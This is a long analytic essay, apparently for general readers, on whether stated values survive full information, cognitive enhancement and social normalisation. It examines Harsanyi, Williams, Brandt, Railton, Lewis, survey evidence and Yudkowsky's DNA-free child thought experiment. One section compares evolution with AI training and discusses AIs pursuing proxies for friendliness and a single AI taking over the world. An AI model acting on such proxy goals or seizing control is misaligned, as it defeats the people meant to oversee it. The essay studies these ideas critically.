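# Do people's stated values survive enhancement, full information and social acceptance?

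## What it means for a stated value to survive idealised conditions

A stated value is something a person, when asked, says they want or care about. Many people say they want to have children of their own, be healthy or stay the person they are. Ethics and economics both rely on answers like these, but writers in both fields have long worried that the answers depend on what people know, how well they think and what those around them find normal. One response is to imagine asking again under idealised conditions, meaning after the person's knowledge, thinking or surroundings have improved in some way. A stated value survives if the person would still hold it then, for its own sake and with roughly the same weight.

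Some well-known ideas depend on what people would say they value if asked again under idealised conditions. Some philosophers hold that what is good for you is whatever an improved version of you, an ideal adviser, would want for you. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a very powerful AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had matured together. In one much-discussed thought experiment, parents can have a healthier child on condition that something else replaces the child's DNA. To say anything useful about these cases, we need to know what would count as still holding the same value after the improvement.

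### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

Economists mostly speak of preferences rather than values. A preference is a comparison, as when someone prefers X to Y. "I want children" makes no such comparison. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi points out that a desire is only a favourable attitude towards one thing, whereas a preference also indicates its priority over other things. He thinks people share much the same basic desires, including good health and having children, and differ mainly in how they rank them. The definition of survival therefore includes weight. Someone who still wants children after learning all the facts, but would now give up very little to have them, has changed in a way that a yes-or-no question would not detect.

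We usually find out what someone prefers by asking them, which gives a stated preference, or by watching what they choose, which gives a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). One objection is that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another.

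A person's words and choices can also conflict. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought that the pleasure is not worth the risk. Jack seeks medical help to stop, but still smokes nearly every time he feels the urge. His choices reveal a preference for smoking, but Harsanyi treats Jack's word, backed by his visit to the doctor, as better evidence of what he prefers.

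Harsanyi defines an idealised preference, which he calls an informed preference, as the one a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, adds thorough deliberation, a calm mood and freedom from errors of reasoning. An example from *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows why the concept is needed. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train. He would rather stay at home longer and could leave at 6.30, but he wrongly believes that he must leave at 6. He therefore says he prefers to leave at 6, and does so. His words and conduct agree, but both differ from his idealised preference, which is to leave at 6.30, because he has one false belief.

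Nobody can observe an idealised preference, and Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs. According to the encyclopedia, there also seems to be no easy way to work out what a person's ideally considered preferences would be from their present preferences and circumstances.

### The man who wants gin

People value a thing intrinsically when they want it for itself, and instrumentally when they want it for what it brings. They often value the same thing in both ways. Harsanyi's concert-goer, for example, may choose a concert for the music and also because friends will be there. People seldom say which kind of value they mean, and often they have never had a chance to find out, because the thing has always come together with what it brings.

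In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drank it, his belief would still explain why.

Williams notes that one can describe the man's desire in two ways. It may be a desire to drink what is in this bottle, which depends on a false belief and disappears once he learns about the petrol. Or it may be a desire to drink gin, in which case he still wants gin after learning about the petrol but no longer thinks this bottle would satisfy him. If he points and says "I want some of that", he could be expressing either desire, so whether his stated want survives depends on which one we take him to mean. Perhaps he wants gin only to relax and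 would be as happy with whisky. A further fact, such as one about his liver, might also put him off gin, so telling him about the petrol tests his want against that fact only.

### Five things that can happen when we ask again

Sometimes a stated value persists. During his last, very painful illness, Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers, saying he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi, who repeats the story, holds that we must accept a patient's well-considered judgement in such a case. Freud knew what the pain was like and what the drugs would do to his mind, so it is hard to name a missing fact that would have changed his answer.

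A value may instead prove instrumental. In an example from Harsanyi, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is nearly useless against it, when medicine A would cure him. If Ron is told this, he asks for A. He wanted B only as a way to get well, and he still wants to get well.

A person can also keep a value and act against it. A music lover may be sure that one concert will be far better than another and still go to the worse one, because the better one costs too much or takes too long to reach. Williams makes the general point that people can have reason to do many things that they have stronger reasons not to do. By the definition above, the music lover's value survives, because music matters to them as much as before and was only outweighed. Choices are therefore unreliable evidence of whether a value has survived, since someone who had stopped caring about music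 would also go to the worse concert. The same problem arises when a parent accepts a healthier child and gives up something they said they valued in return. To tell an outweighed value from an abandoned one, we need to know what the person would do if acting on the value meant giving up less, or whether they regret what they gave up.

The hardest result to judge is a new value replacing an old one. An engineering student may learn mathematics as a tool for computations and come to love it for itself, a change Harsanyi calls transmutation. If the student then loses interest in engineering altogether, it is hard to tell whether they wanted mathematics all along or have become someone with different wants. Greaves and Lederman report that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others allow idealisation to change even those. Harsanyi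 does not treat every new end as an improvement. Making money or keeping fit can begin as a means, become the centre of a person's life and displace things they have more reason to value.

Williams offers a partial test. In his account, a new motive belongs to a person if they could reach it by deliberating, which includes using their imagination, from motives they already have. He uses the example of Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to join. If he woke up one day longing to be an officer, we would have no ground, on Williams's account, for saying that he had discovered what he really wanted. The test is partial because Williams deliberately doesn't set precise limits on what counts as deliberation.

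There may be no determinate answer to what a person would value under idealised conditions. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying noise and asked whether they would hear it again for a sum of money made from the first three digits of their social security number. The researchers then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept. People with numbers above the median demanded 60 per cent more than people with numbers below it. The participants had just heard the noise, so ignorance of what it was like cannot explain the difference. Sugden concludes that in such cases there may be no considered preference to find.

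The encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in someone's preferences: those that more thought would close in exactly one way, those it could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close. For example, a person may never be able to say whether they would prefer the loss of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Some economists reply to findings like Ariely's that people discover their underlying preferences with enough experience. Sugden calls the evidence mixed, because some of the anomalies fade with practice and others do not. He also doubts that a want must pass any such test before it counts. On a hot day he buys a chilled sweet drink that he would not have bought from a lower shelf, and he still values being able to get what he wants when he wants it. That seems right for a cold drink, but it is less persuasive for a decision about having a child,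 where a preference that depends on how the options are presented is a poor basis for acting.

### What each condition changes

Full information is one of three idealising conditions. It changes a person's beliefs so that they know, and vividly grasp, every fact relevant to the choice. The grasp must be vivid because of a case that Williams raises. Someone may favour a development only because they have not imagined well enough what it would be like, and they may lose the desire once they have a more concrete sense of what it involves, even though they never believed anything false.

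Enhancement of the judge means that the person choosing is more intelligent or self-controlled than they are now. It is different from enhancing the child or the body that the choice is about. Jack the smoker shows why enhancement is a separate condition from full information. He already knows the risks and has thought them through, so more information would not help him. With more self-control, he would do what he already says he prefers.

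Social normalisation means that the option is common, familiar and accepted among the people around the chooser. Unlike the other conditions, it changes the chooser's surroundings, which does not in itself correct any mistake. The encyclopedia distinguishes preference changes caused by new beliefs from changes in a person's basic values, and it lists social imitation and parental influence among the causes that researchers have proposed. Neighbours may give someone new information by showing that a fear was groundless, or the person may come to want what the neighbours want without learning anything. Harsanyi refuses to count preferences as real if people talk themselves into them because they are fashionable.

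### Why a survey answer is weak evidence

We can't reliably learn what people would want under improved conditions by describing those conditions in a questionnaire, because people predict their own choices badly even in familiar situations. Economists call the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose hypothetical bias. Kanya and colleagues (2019) pooled comparisons from health and other fields and found that people said they would pay, on average, 3.2 times what they actually paid. The ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, so no single adjustment would correct all the answers.

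*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) uses a large American panel study to compare people's predictions about working in poor health with what later happened. In 2016 interviewers asked people how likely they were to be working for pay in two years' time if their health were good, and how likely if it were poor. In 2018 the interviewers recorded each person's health and whether they had work. Among people aged 50 to 65, the predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by 24.2 percentage points. The actual outcomes implied 15.8 points, or 13.8 after an adjustment that used people's own predictions to allow for hidden differences between them. The gap was wider at ages 60 to 65, with 24.9 points predicted against 10.8.

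People's forecasts were wrong mainly about poor health. They put their chance of being out of work in poor health at 38.5 per cent, whereas the outcomes imply 31.0 per cent. For good health they said 14.3 per cent, close to the 15.2 per cent that the outcomes imply. Four in five of them were in good health when they answered, so most of the error concerned a state they had to imagine. This is limited evidence about values, since whether a sick person works also depends on money and employers, and a forecast of one's own employment is not quite a statement of what one values. Still, people made this error about illness, which is about as ordinary as a hypothetical can be, and over only two years.

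Distance may be part of the cause. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025) draws on a theory that people think more abstractly about whatever is remote in time or place, concerns somebody else or seems improbable. A question about a child without DNA is remote in most of these ways. Self-image may also contribute. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 people to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in cost and in lives saved. Some respondents first read a short text that warned them about hypothetical bias and urged them to answer as if the choice were real. They were willing to pay less to save lives than the other respondents, so a paragraph of instructions can change people's answers even about something they regard as sacred. Nobody in either group actually paid anything,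 so we can't tell from this experiment which answers were closer to the truth.

Survey answers are still somewhat informative, and a "no" may be more informative than a "yes". Before there was a genetic test for Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disease, far more people at risk said they would take one than later did. But nobody who had said they did not intend to take the test later took it, according to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study* (2008), the plan for a survey on testing for a bone disease.

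Making survey answers better predictors of behaviour would solve only part of the problem. The man who doesn't know that his bottle contains petrol says he would drink from it, and when handed a glass, he does. His answer has no hypothetical bias, but it would not survive his learning what is in the bottle. Behaviour is therefore not the standard that survey answers ought to meet. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults on social media, argues that what people say after enough time to reflect may be closer to what they want than what they click on. It also concedes that true preferences may be impossible to ascertain. If the study is right about reflection, the useful surveys will give people facts and time to think, then ask what they would give up for the things they say they value.

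## The offer of a healthier child without DNA

The DNA offer comes from *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a four-hour Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the dangers of AI. Dwarkesh Patel spoke in April 2023 with Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Part of the interview was about whether people still want what natural selection shaped them to pursue. They had in mind inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how far an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. A child carries half of a person's genes and a niece about a quarter, so two nieces count roughly as much as one child.

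Patel thought that people had not strayed far from this, because most still want children, have them and look after their relatives. Yudkowsky replied that wanting children is different from wanting fitness. He thought the difference would show once someone offered people children without the genes.

### How the exchange went

Yudkowsky imagined a parent receiving a credible offer to have children who are much healthier, a bit smarter and a bit more cheerful, as long as another material replaces the children's DNA. The new material would age more slowly and spare the children both DNA damage and the chemical changes to DNA that make cells lose their specialised character with age. The children would still be similar to the parent. Yudkowsky expected many people who want children to accept.

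Patel first replied that genes might lose nothing by this, since replicating in another material still counts as replicating. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a total rewrite, in which the new cells would not keep the old information. Patel then predicted that most people would refuse.

Yudkowsky agreed that parents might refuse because the offer would sound weird. He then supposed that the offer was credible and that all their friends were accepting it. He also thought that smarter people would be more likely to accept, because intelligence makes it easier to get used to strange ideas. Patel said that most people are not that smart. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it is impolite to tell people who say they would never accept that they would change their minds if we kept raising their intelligence. He suggested leaving intelligence out and supposing only that the replacement was normal. He asked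 whether parents would then choose sicker and less intelligent children out of a sentimental attachment to one molecule.

Patel still thought they would, although he admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky knew. He said he would have his own children use the new cells. Yudkowsky said he would too, and told Patel it was a little condescending to imagine other people clinging to a choice that he and Patel both thought was wrong. Patel said he didn't mean those people were stupid, only that "they're not weirdos like me and you".

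### Other versions of the offer

Similar thought experiments appeared before and after the interview. A participant in a 2022 forum exchange proposed one about genetic engineering. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) asked about children made of silicon. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes another version in *A lot of people want kids*.

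| Version | What changes | What the child gains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange, 2022 | A great many genes, still in DNA | Intelligence, strength, height, fewer genetic diseases | The parents' sense that the child is theirs |
| Soares, 2022 | The genome gives way to silicon | Nothing stated | The parents' love for the child |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 | All the DNA and the information in it | Much better health, some intelligence and cheerfulness | Resemblance to the parent |
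| *A lot of people want kids*, 2025 | The DNA in all of a person's cells | Immunity to all illness and a longer healthy life | Personality; no harmful side effects |

The forum version was a reply to someone who had pointed out that people usually adopt only as a last resort. Its author also preferred having children to adopting them, but would happily have changed most of their genes. On this view, parents care that a child has its mother's eyes, not how the cells produce them. The child in this version still has DNA, so the case tests only whether parents are attached to their own sequence.

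Soares asks whether, if your children were going to move to silicon, you would protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake. He offers no gain in health, so the parent has no incentive to agree to the move. But the test is very easy to pass, because a parent could be seriously upset about losing the genome and still not think that almost everything of value was lost.

The 2025 version removes several reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the treatment is safe and leaves the personality alone, whereas the 2023 offer promised a more cheerful child, which some parents might see as a different child. They expect some holdouts at first and near-universal use once the treatment is cheap and reliable. They also write of parents who would be thrilled to hear that their children had received it. But these parents already have a child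 they love, whom their genes have helped to shape. Accepting a cure for a six-year-old daughter is little evidence of what her parents wanted when they decided to conceive her.

### Would parents accept?

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people like having children and families but do not care about propagating their DNA.

1. Parents would accept the offer if it were credible, safe and normal.
2. If people would give something up under those conditions, they do not want it for its own sake.
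3. So people do not want copies of their genes for their own sake. They want children.

Nobody seems to have tested the first premise by putting the offer to a sample of parents. Polls about gene editing come closest. In a December 2018 AP-NORC poll, about seven in ten Americans favoured editing genes to prevent an incurable or fatal disease (Medical Xpress, 2018). Science News' *Most Americans think it's OK to tweak a baby's genes* describes another American poll, in which 19 per cent called it appropriate to edit a baby's genes for higher intelligence and 80 per cent said it would take medical technology too far. If those answers are a guide, the "bit smarter" part of Yudkowsky's offer could put some parents off, and the 2025 version, which promises only health, would appeal to more of them.

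People may disapprove of a technology in general and still want it for their own family. In Medical Xpress' *US survey finds high interest in polygenic screening, genetic editing of embryos* (2023), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer says that lots of people in her survey were interested in services that would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college only from 3 to 5 per cent. In the Science News poll, 71 per cent of people who already knew about gene editing approved of using it to cure a disease present at birth, compared with 64 per cent of the others. This fits Yudkowsky's view that strangeness accounts for part of the resistance, though people who already liked the idea may have read more about it. All these questions concern changes to a small part of the child's DNA, so a parent could welcome every one of them and still refuse to have all of it replaced.

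When Patel predicted that some parents would refuse, Yudkowsky blamed the weirdness of the offer and added the condition that it no longer seemed weird. If parents still refused, he could say that they were not yet intelligent enough. A premise that gains a condition for every refusal cannot turn out false, so it predicts nothing. To test it, someone would have to fix the conditions in advance and say how many refusals would count against it. The 2025 version is easier to test because it predicts near-universal use of a cheap and proven treatment, which might not happen. But even near-universal use would have more than one possible explanation, since some parents might give in only because every other child in the class was never ill.

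### A control offer

The second premise is weaker than the first. A parent who chooses the healthier child may still want to share DNA with their child for its own sake, but want health more, just as the music lover who skips the better concert still cares about music.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose each extra healthy year in the child's life counts as one point, and the full offer brings 20 points. A parent may value the DNA itself, and may also dislike any strange procedure on a child, whatever it replaces. If *h* is the health gain, *d* is the value the parent places on the DNA and *s* is the strength of the parent's dislike of strangeness, all in points, the parent accepts when *h* is greater than *d* + *s*.

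The control offer replaces the DNA and brings no gain in health, so *h* is zero. A second control leaves the DNA alone and replaces the child's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with an artificial version that works exactly as well.

| Parent | Worth of DNA | Cost of strangeness | Full offer | DNA control | Haemoglobin control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | +20, accepts | 0, indifferent | 0, indifferent |
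| Ben | 2 | 0 | +18, accepts | −2, refuses | 0, indifferent |
| Cara | 0 | 2 | +18, accepts | −2, refuses | −2, refuses |
| Dev | 30 | 0 | −10, refuses | −30, refuses | 0, indifferent |

Ana, Ben and Cara all accept the full offer. Ben still wants his child to have DNA for its own sake, but he values the child's health more. The DNA control distinguishes him from Ana, and the haemoglobin control distinguishes him from Cara, who dislikes odd procedures but has no feelings about DNA. The argument from the DNA offer works only if most parents are like Ana, but their acceptance shows only that they are not like Dev.

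In practice, few people would report being exactly indifferent, and many would refuse a pointless procedure on principle, so a questionnaire could add one healthy year to each control. Ana would then accept the DNA control and Ben would still refuse it. The method also assumes that people find both replacements equally strange, which is a harder problem. Someone who learned at school that DNA makes us who we are may find losing it much more disturbing than losing haemoglobin, even if they don't value DNA for itself. They would then give the same answers as Ben.

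Rob Bensinger, commenting on Soares's post, suggests the opposite trade. Richer countries have lower birth rates, so parents might leave the most descendants by raising a large number of poor children with few options. Bensinger says that parents who were really maximising their fitness would find this tempting, and that it would be very odd for them to react with revulsion. Revulsion at the idea is good evidence that parents rank their children's welfare above the spread of their genes. Like the DNA offer, it doesn't show whether they care a little about spreading their genes or not at all.

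Another part of the conclusion is that people want children, but the offer doesn't test this because the parent gets a child whether they accept or refuse. Someone who wanted children only as company in old age would accept as readily as anyone else.

### Is it the molecule or the information?

Patel's first reply was that genes may do just as well in another material. A later essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), defends this more carefully. It points out that "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of, and argues that natural selection works on units of heredity. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, organisms would carry several spare genomes in every cell, which would burden them very little. In fact, human red blood cells discard their nuclei. The essay concludes that passing on your traits is the same as passing on your genes, so a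 parent who accepts the offer because the child will still take after them has not given up on genetic fitness.

Yudkowsky told Patel that the offer involves a total rewrite, which is hard to reconcile with his promise that the child will be similar to the parent. If a girl has her mother's eyes and can pass them on, the new material must carry some of the information that was in her mother's genes. If it carries none, the resemblance must have another source, such as a designer who models the child on its parents, and the child's own children would then need the designer too. Parents might accept one of these arrangements and reject the other, but it is unclear from the offer which they would get.

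A commenter on Soares's post, TurnTrout, argues that the history of evolution can't settle which kind of copying counts as fitness. Until now every heritable trait has been carried by one kind of genetic material, so the record fits "copies of genomes" and "copies of the relevant information" equally well. This seems right, and it means that whether the accepting parents have abandoned fitness depends on how we define it. What the parents want doesn't depend on the definition, and we could ask them about losing the molecule while keeping the traits, and then about losing the traits as well. The DNA offer covers only the first case, so acceptance would show at most that parents are not much attached to the molecule, and they could still want very much to pass on their traits.

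### People who care about bloodlines

Some people say they do care about their line of descent. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell cites the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies, and the command to be fruitful and multiply. In the discussion that followed, Cannell added that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of their children and kin was pursuing genetic fitness without having a term for it. Shoshannah Tekofsky, another commenter on Soares's post, knows people who make all their major life decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind.

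These values are real, but it is unclear what exactly people value. A duke who wants his line to continue could mean several things, like the man who points at a bottle and says "I want some of that". The duke might want heirs who bear his name and keep his land, or grandchildren who look like him, but he could not have meant DNA. Tekofsky says that she identifies strongly with something like a bloodline but that her mediocre eyesight isn't part of it, so she would presumably be glad to see that bit of the genome go. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try to have as many genetic descendants as possible enjoy beating the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children if those became common. They allow that a few people may care about their genes deeply and robustly. A few exceptions would not defeat the argument, but neither side has counted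 how many there are.

### Imagined choices and actual ones

Patel mainly argued that we should go by the evidence we have, which is that people still have children in a world very unlike the one their ancestors evolved in. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet offered them better children with less DNA. He said that by Patel's reasoning we should expect the calendar never to reach 2024, since it never had before. Patel answered that we have strong reasons to expect the next year to arrive, but that preferences are less predictable. For instance, he would not assume that future people would choose four eyes, even if it improved their vision. Yudkowsky said that there was no established preference for four eyes, whereas parents already go to some lengths to make their children healthier.

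Yudkowsky is right that birth rates can't settle the matter, because until now every child has had DNA. But what he says about parents and health is only a reason to expect them to care a lot about health when they choose. It doesn't show how much they would care about DNA.

Some existing behaviour does distinguish wanting to spread one's genes from wanting children. *A lot of people want kids* notes that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes ought to be paying the banks. Martin Randall found that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that the rules on abstinence and regular donation make it harder to find a partner. He still counts donation as evidence that people are not maximising their fitness, but weaker evidence than it first appears. Yudkowsky also told Patel that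 he could have a gallon jar of his own DNA made by a standard laboratory technique and evidently didn't want one. Patel's lack of interest shows that he isn't trying to accumulate DNA, but on the view that selection works on traits, the jar wouldn't increase his fitness anyway.

Randall has a more general doubt about asking people what they would do. Soares asked readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of beautiful things to have more descendants. Randall points out that in present society people would disapprove of anyone who said yes, so someone bent on having descendants would say no, like everyone else. Another commenter, Alex Flint, replied that we can still question ourselves honestly in private. Randall thinks people are poor liars and may have come to believe the acceptable answer. The same doubt applies to the DNA offer, since "I would choose the healthier child" is what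 a good parent is supposed to say.

Yudkowsky was right that there was no counter-evidence in the room, but the only two people in it were both sympathetic to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. People outside the room already disagreed. When Soares asked whether readers fundamentally cared that their children had genomes, the commenter PashaKamyshev answered "Yes, obviously i do", adding that people without genomes were not a real possibility and that genetic engineering was distasteful. Part of that reply rejects the hypothetical instead of answering it. But PashaKamyshev also reports having held exactly Soares's view eight years earlier, before marrying and having a child. One person's testimony proves little about parents in general, but it is a reason not to assume that people who know more about having children will care less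 about genes.

### The comparison with AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use the DNA offer as a warning about AI. They say natural selection shaped people by a single standard, genetic fitness, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with fitness, such as sex, tasty food and children. Technology then lets people have those things without increasing their fitness. Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. *A lot of people want kids* predicts that such AIs would eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control and DNA-free children are to fitness.

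The main reply, made by Quintin Pope in a comment on Soares's post, is that AI training works differently from evolution. Pope explains that evolution could only adjust how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that each person's values then formed during their lifetime. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't select for brains that valued it. Training adjusts an AI's thinking and values directly, and the AI will presumably have a concept of human values while that happens. James Payor objects that training is as blind as evolution, because it keeps whichever small changes improve the results and can't work on values separately. Pope answers that the important difference is the extra step between genes and values, which AI training doesn't have.

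Cannell replies instead that humans are a success by evolution's own standard. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for copies of its genes, Cannell puts humans above 10,000. Critics in the discussion object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. They describe a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. That gene will spread even if it drives the species to extinction. Cannell considers this a quibble, since humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. But in a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell grants that the comparison fails if one AI suddenly takes over the world, because the outcome would then depend on a single mind, as if one medieval person had acquired powerful magic.

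*The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends dropping the analogy with evolution because we can now observe how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. Even poor evidence of that kind is better than the analogy, just as reports from a particular war are a better guide to its casualties than the average for all wars. The essay accepts one modest lesson from evolution, that selecting for one thing can produce creatures with other goals. Contraception is enough to show this, whether or not parents would accept the DNA offer.

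## Full information

A parent who refuses the DNA offer may know too little about it. Many philosophers have used the condition of full information to define what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi among those who developed or endorsed such definitions. Anyone who says that people would still want children if they knew everything needs to explain what knowing everything would involve, and these definitions are the most careful attempts to do so.

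### From wanting to informed wanting

The simplest definition is that something is good for you if you want it. This fails because you might want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how philosophers have repaired the definition in stages. They first ask what you would want if you had full information about the drug and its consequences. But you would also need to know the alternatives, understand what you learned and reason properly about how to achieve your ends. Even that may not tell you which of two films to see, because you need to know how each would affect you, and only someone who has watched both knows that.

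By this stage the informed person is very different from you. Suppose an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self would like to tackle a hard problem, but that tells us very little about what would be good for the labourer. The last revision is to ask what the informed self, now acting as an "ideal adviser", would want the actual person to want.

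On nearly all these accounts, something is good for a person if and only if the person would respond to it in a certain way under certain ideal conditions. The accounts differ on which conditions and which response.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett argues in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt took from therapy only the part that confronts people with facts and logic. In the test, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may use praise, blame, rewards, punishments or personal prestige to influence the result, which keeps the test separate from social normalisation. Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires and counts a desire as rational if it would survive the test and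 irrational if not.

Brandt accepted that some desires pass his test only because people learned them so firmly in early life that no fact can shift them. Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends to drink would also pass. He suggests dividing desires into those that the facts would weaken, those that they would create or strengthen, and those that they would leave unchanged. The wish for children might belong in the last group. Someone who grew up expecting to be a parent could go through Brandt's procedure and still want children as much as before, which would show that the wish is hard to change but not that the facts support it.

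Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a person, A, who becomes A+, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A and A's surroundings, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. We then ask A+ what A+ would want to want in A's actual situation. Railton's condition includes some enhancement of the judge as well as information.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, and milk is familiar. He is also dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and help with the homesickness, though Lonnie would find them distasteful. So Lonnie-Plus would want to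 drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, already wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and that these facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want.

Whether Lonnie's own desire for milk survives depends on why he wants it. If he wants it only to settle his stomach, he will stop wanting it when he learns what it would do. If he wants the taste of home for its own sake, he may still crave milk after learning every fact about digestion, and Brandt would have to call that craving rational, even though Lonnie-Plus would still want him to drink something else.

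In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of a 1989 paper, David Lewis gives a third version, defining a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as completely as possible what the thing would be like. Sobel points out that Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Nick Bostrom later used this definition to argue that people's values may include ways of living that they cannot yet appreciate.

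| Account | Ideal condition | What we ask |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts | Do you still want it? |
| Railton | Complete knowledge and faultless reasoning about means | What would you want to want in your actual self's place? |
| Lewis | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | Do you want to want it? |

### Why an adviser's wishes for you differ from the adviser's own

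A person's fully informed self, A+, has different needs from the actual self, A, whom it advises. As Railton notes, A+ already knows everything, and so presumably does not want to learn more, but may still want A to want more knowledge. Shemmer describes an informed self who has tasted many good wines and now wants expensive ones, but knows that the actual self, with a less developed palate, would not enjoy them enough to justify the price.

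The same difference can arise over children. An adviser who knows vividly what it is like to raise four children may not want to raise another, but still want the actual person to have one. So "Would you still want children?" and "Would you want your present self to want children?" can have different answers. A stated wish survives, in the sense defined earlier, only if the answer to the first question is yes.

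It is also unclear why the adviser's wishes should be good for the person advised. Shemmer's character John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which would suit John. An informed self who wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self would be perverse. We could require advisers to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the adviser's wishes were supposed to define. Shemmer proposes that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. On this view, if an informed self underwent a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, it could not reasonably want the actual self to convert as well.

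### Five assumptions and their critics

A claim about what people would want under full information usually relies on several assumptions.

1. The facts have one correct presentation, or the presentation makes no difference.
2. One mind could take in all the relevant facts, including what each life is like.
3. The informed person can speak for the original person.
4. The answer would serve the purposes for which people wanted it.
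5. The informed answer deserves more weight than the actual one.

#### The same facts, presented differently

Brandt imagines a Harvard professor considering a job offer in Los Angeles, and suggests that the professor ask which post he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) discusses this case in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* and objects that the same facts can be presented in many ways that move us differently. The professor could study a table of commuting times or watch an hour of film from a car in traffic. He might learn the same facts either way but end up with different preferences. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't settle which to use, because facts can be vivid in more than one way.

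The DNA offer has this problem too. Someone could tell parents either that their child will have none of their DNA, or that their child will resemble them and be much healthier. Both descriptions fit the 2023 version of the offer. Joe Carlsmith makes a related criticism of idealised values in general, which is that different ways of idealising the same person may give different results.

Railton has two replies. The first is that people with more similar beliefs tend to have more similar desires, so fixing all of someone's beliefs might largely fix what they want. But he adds the proviso "given a choice of language", which leaves Velleman room to ask who chooses the language. Railton also allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one life would be best for the person. The commenter torekp suggests something similar in the discussion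 of *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's online outline of Sobel's work. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can say that neither life is better, and the theory does not need to rank them.

This is a good reply, and it suggests a stricter standard, that a stated value survives only if it survives every fair presentation of the facts. If a parent's attachment to DNA disappears whenever someone mentions the child's health first and returns whenever someone mentions the DNA first, we should not say it has survived.

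#### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Some knowledge of what a life is like comes only from living it, so the informed person would have to experience each possible life rather than read about it. Sobel considers two ways of doing this.

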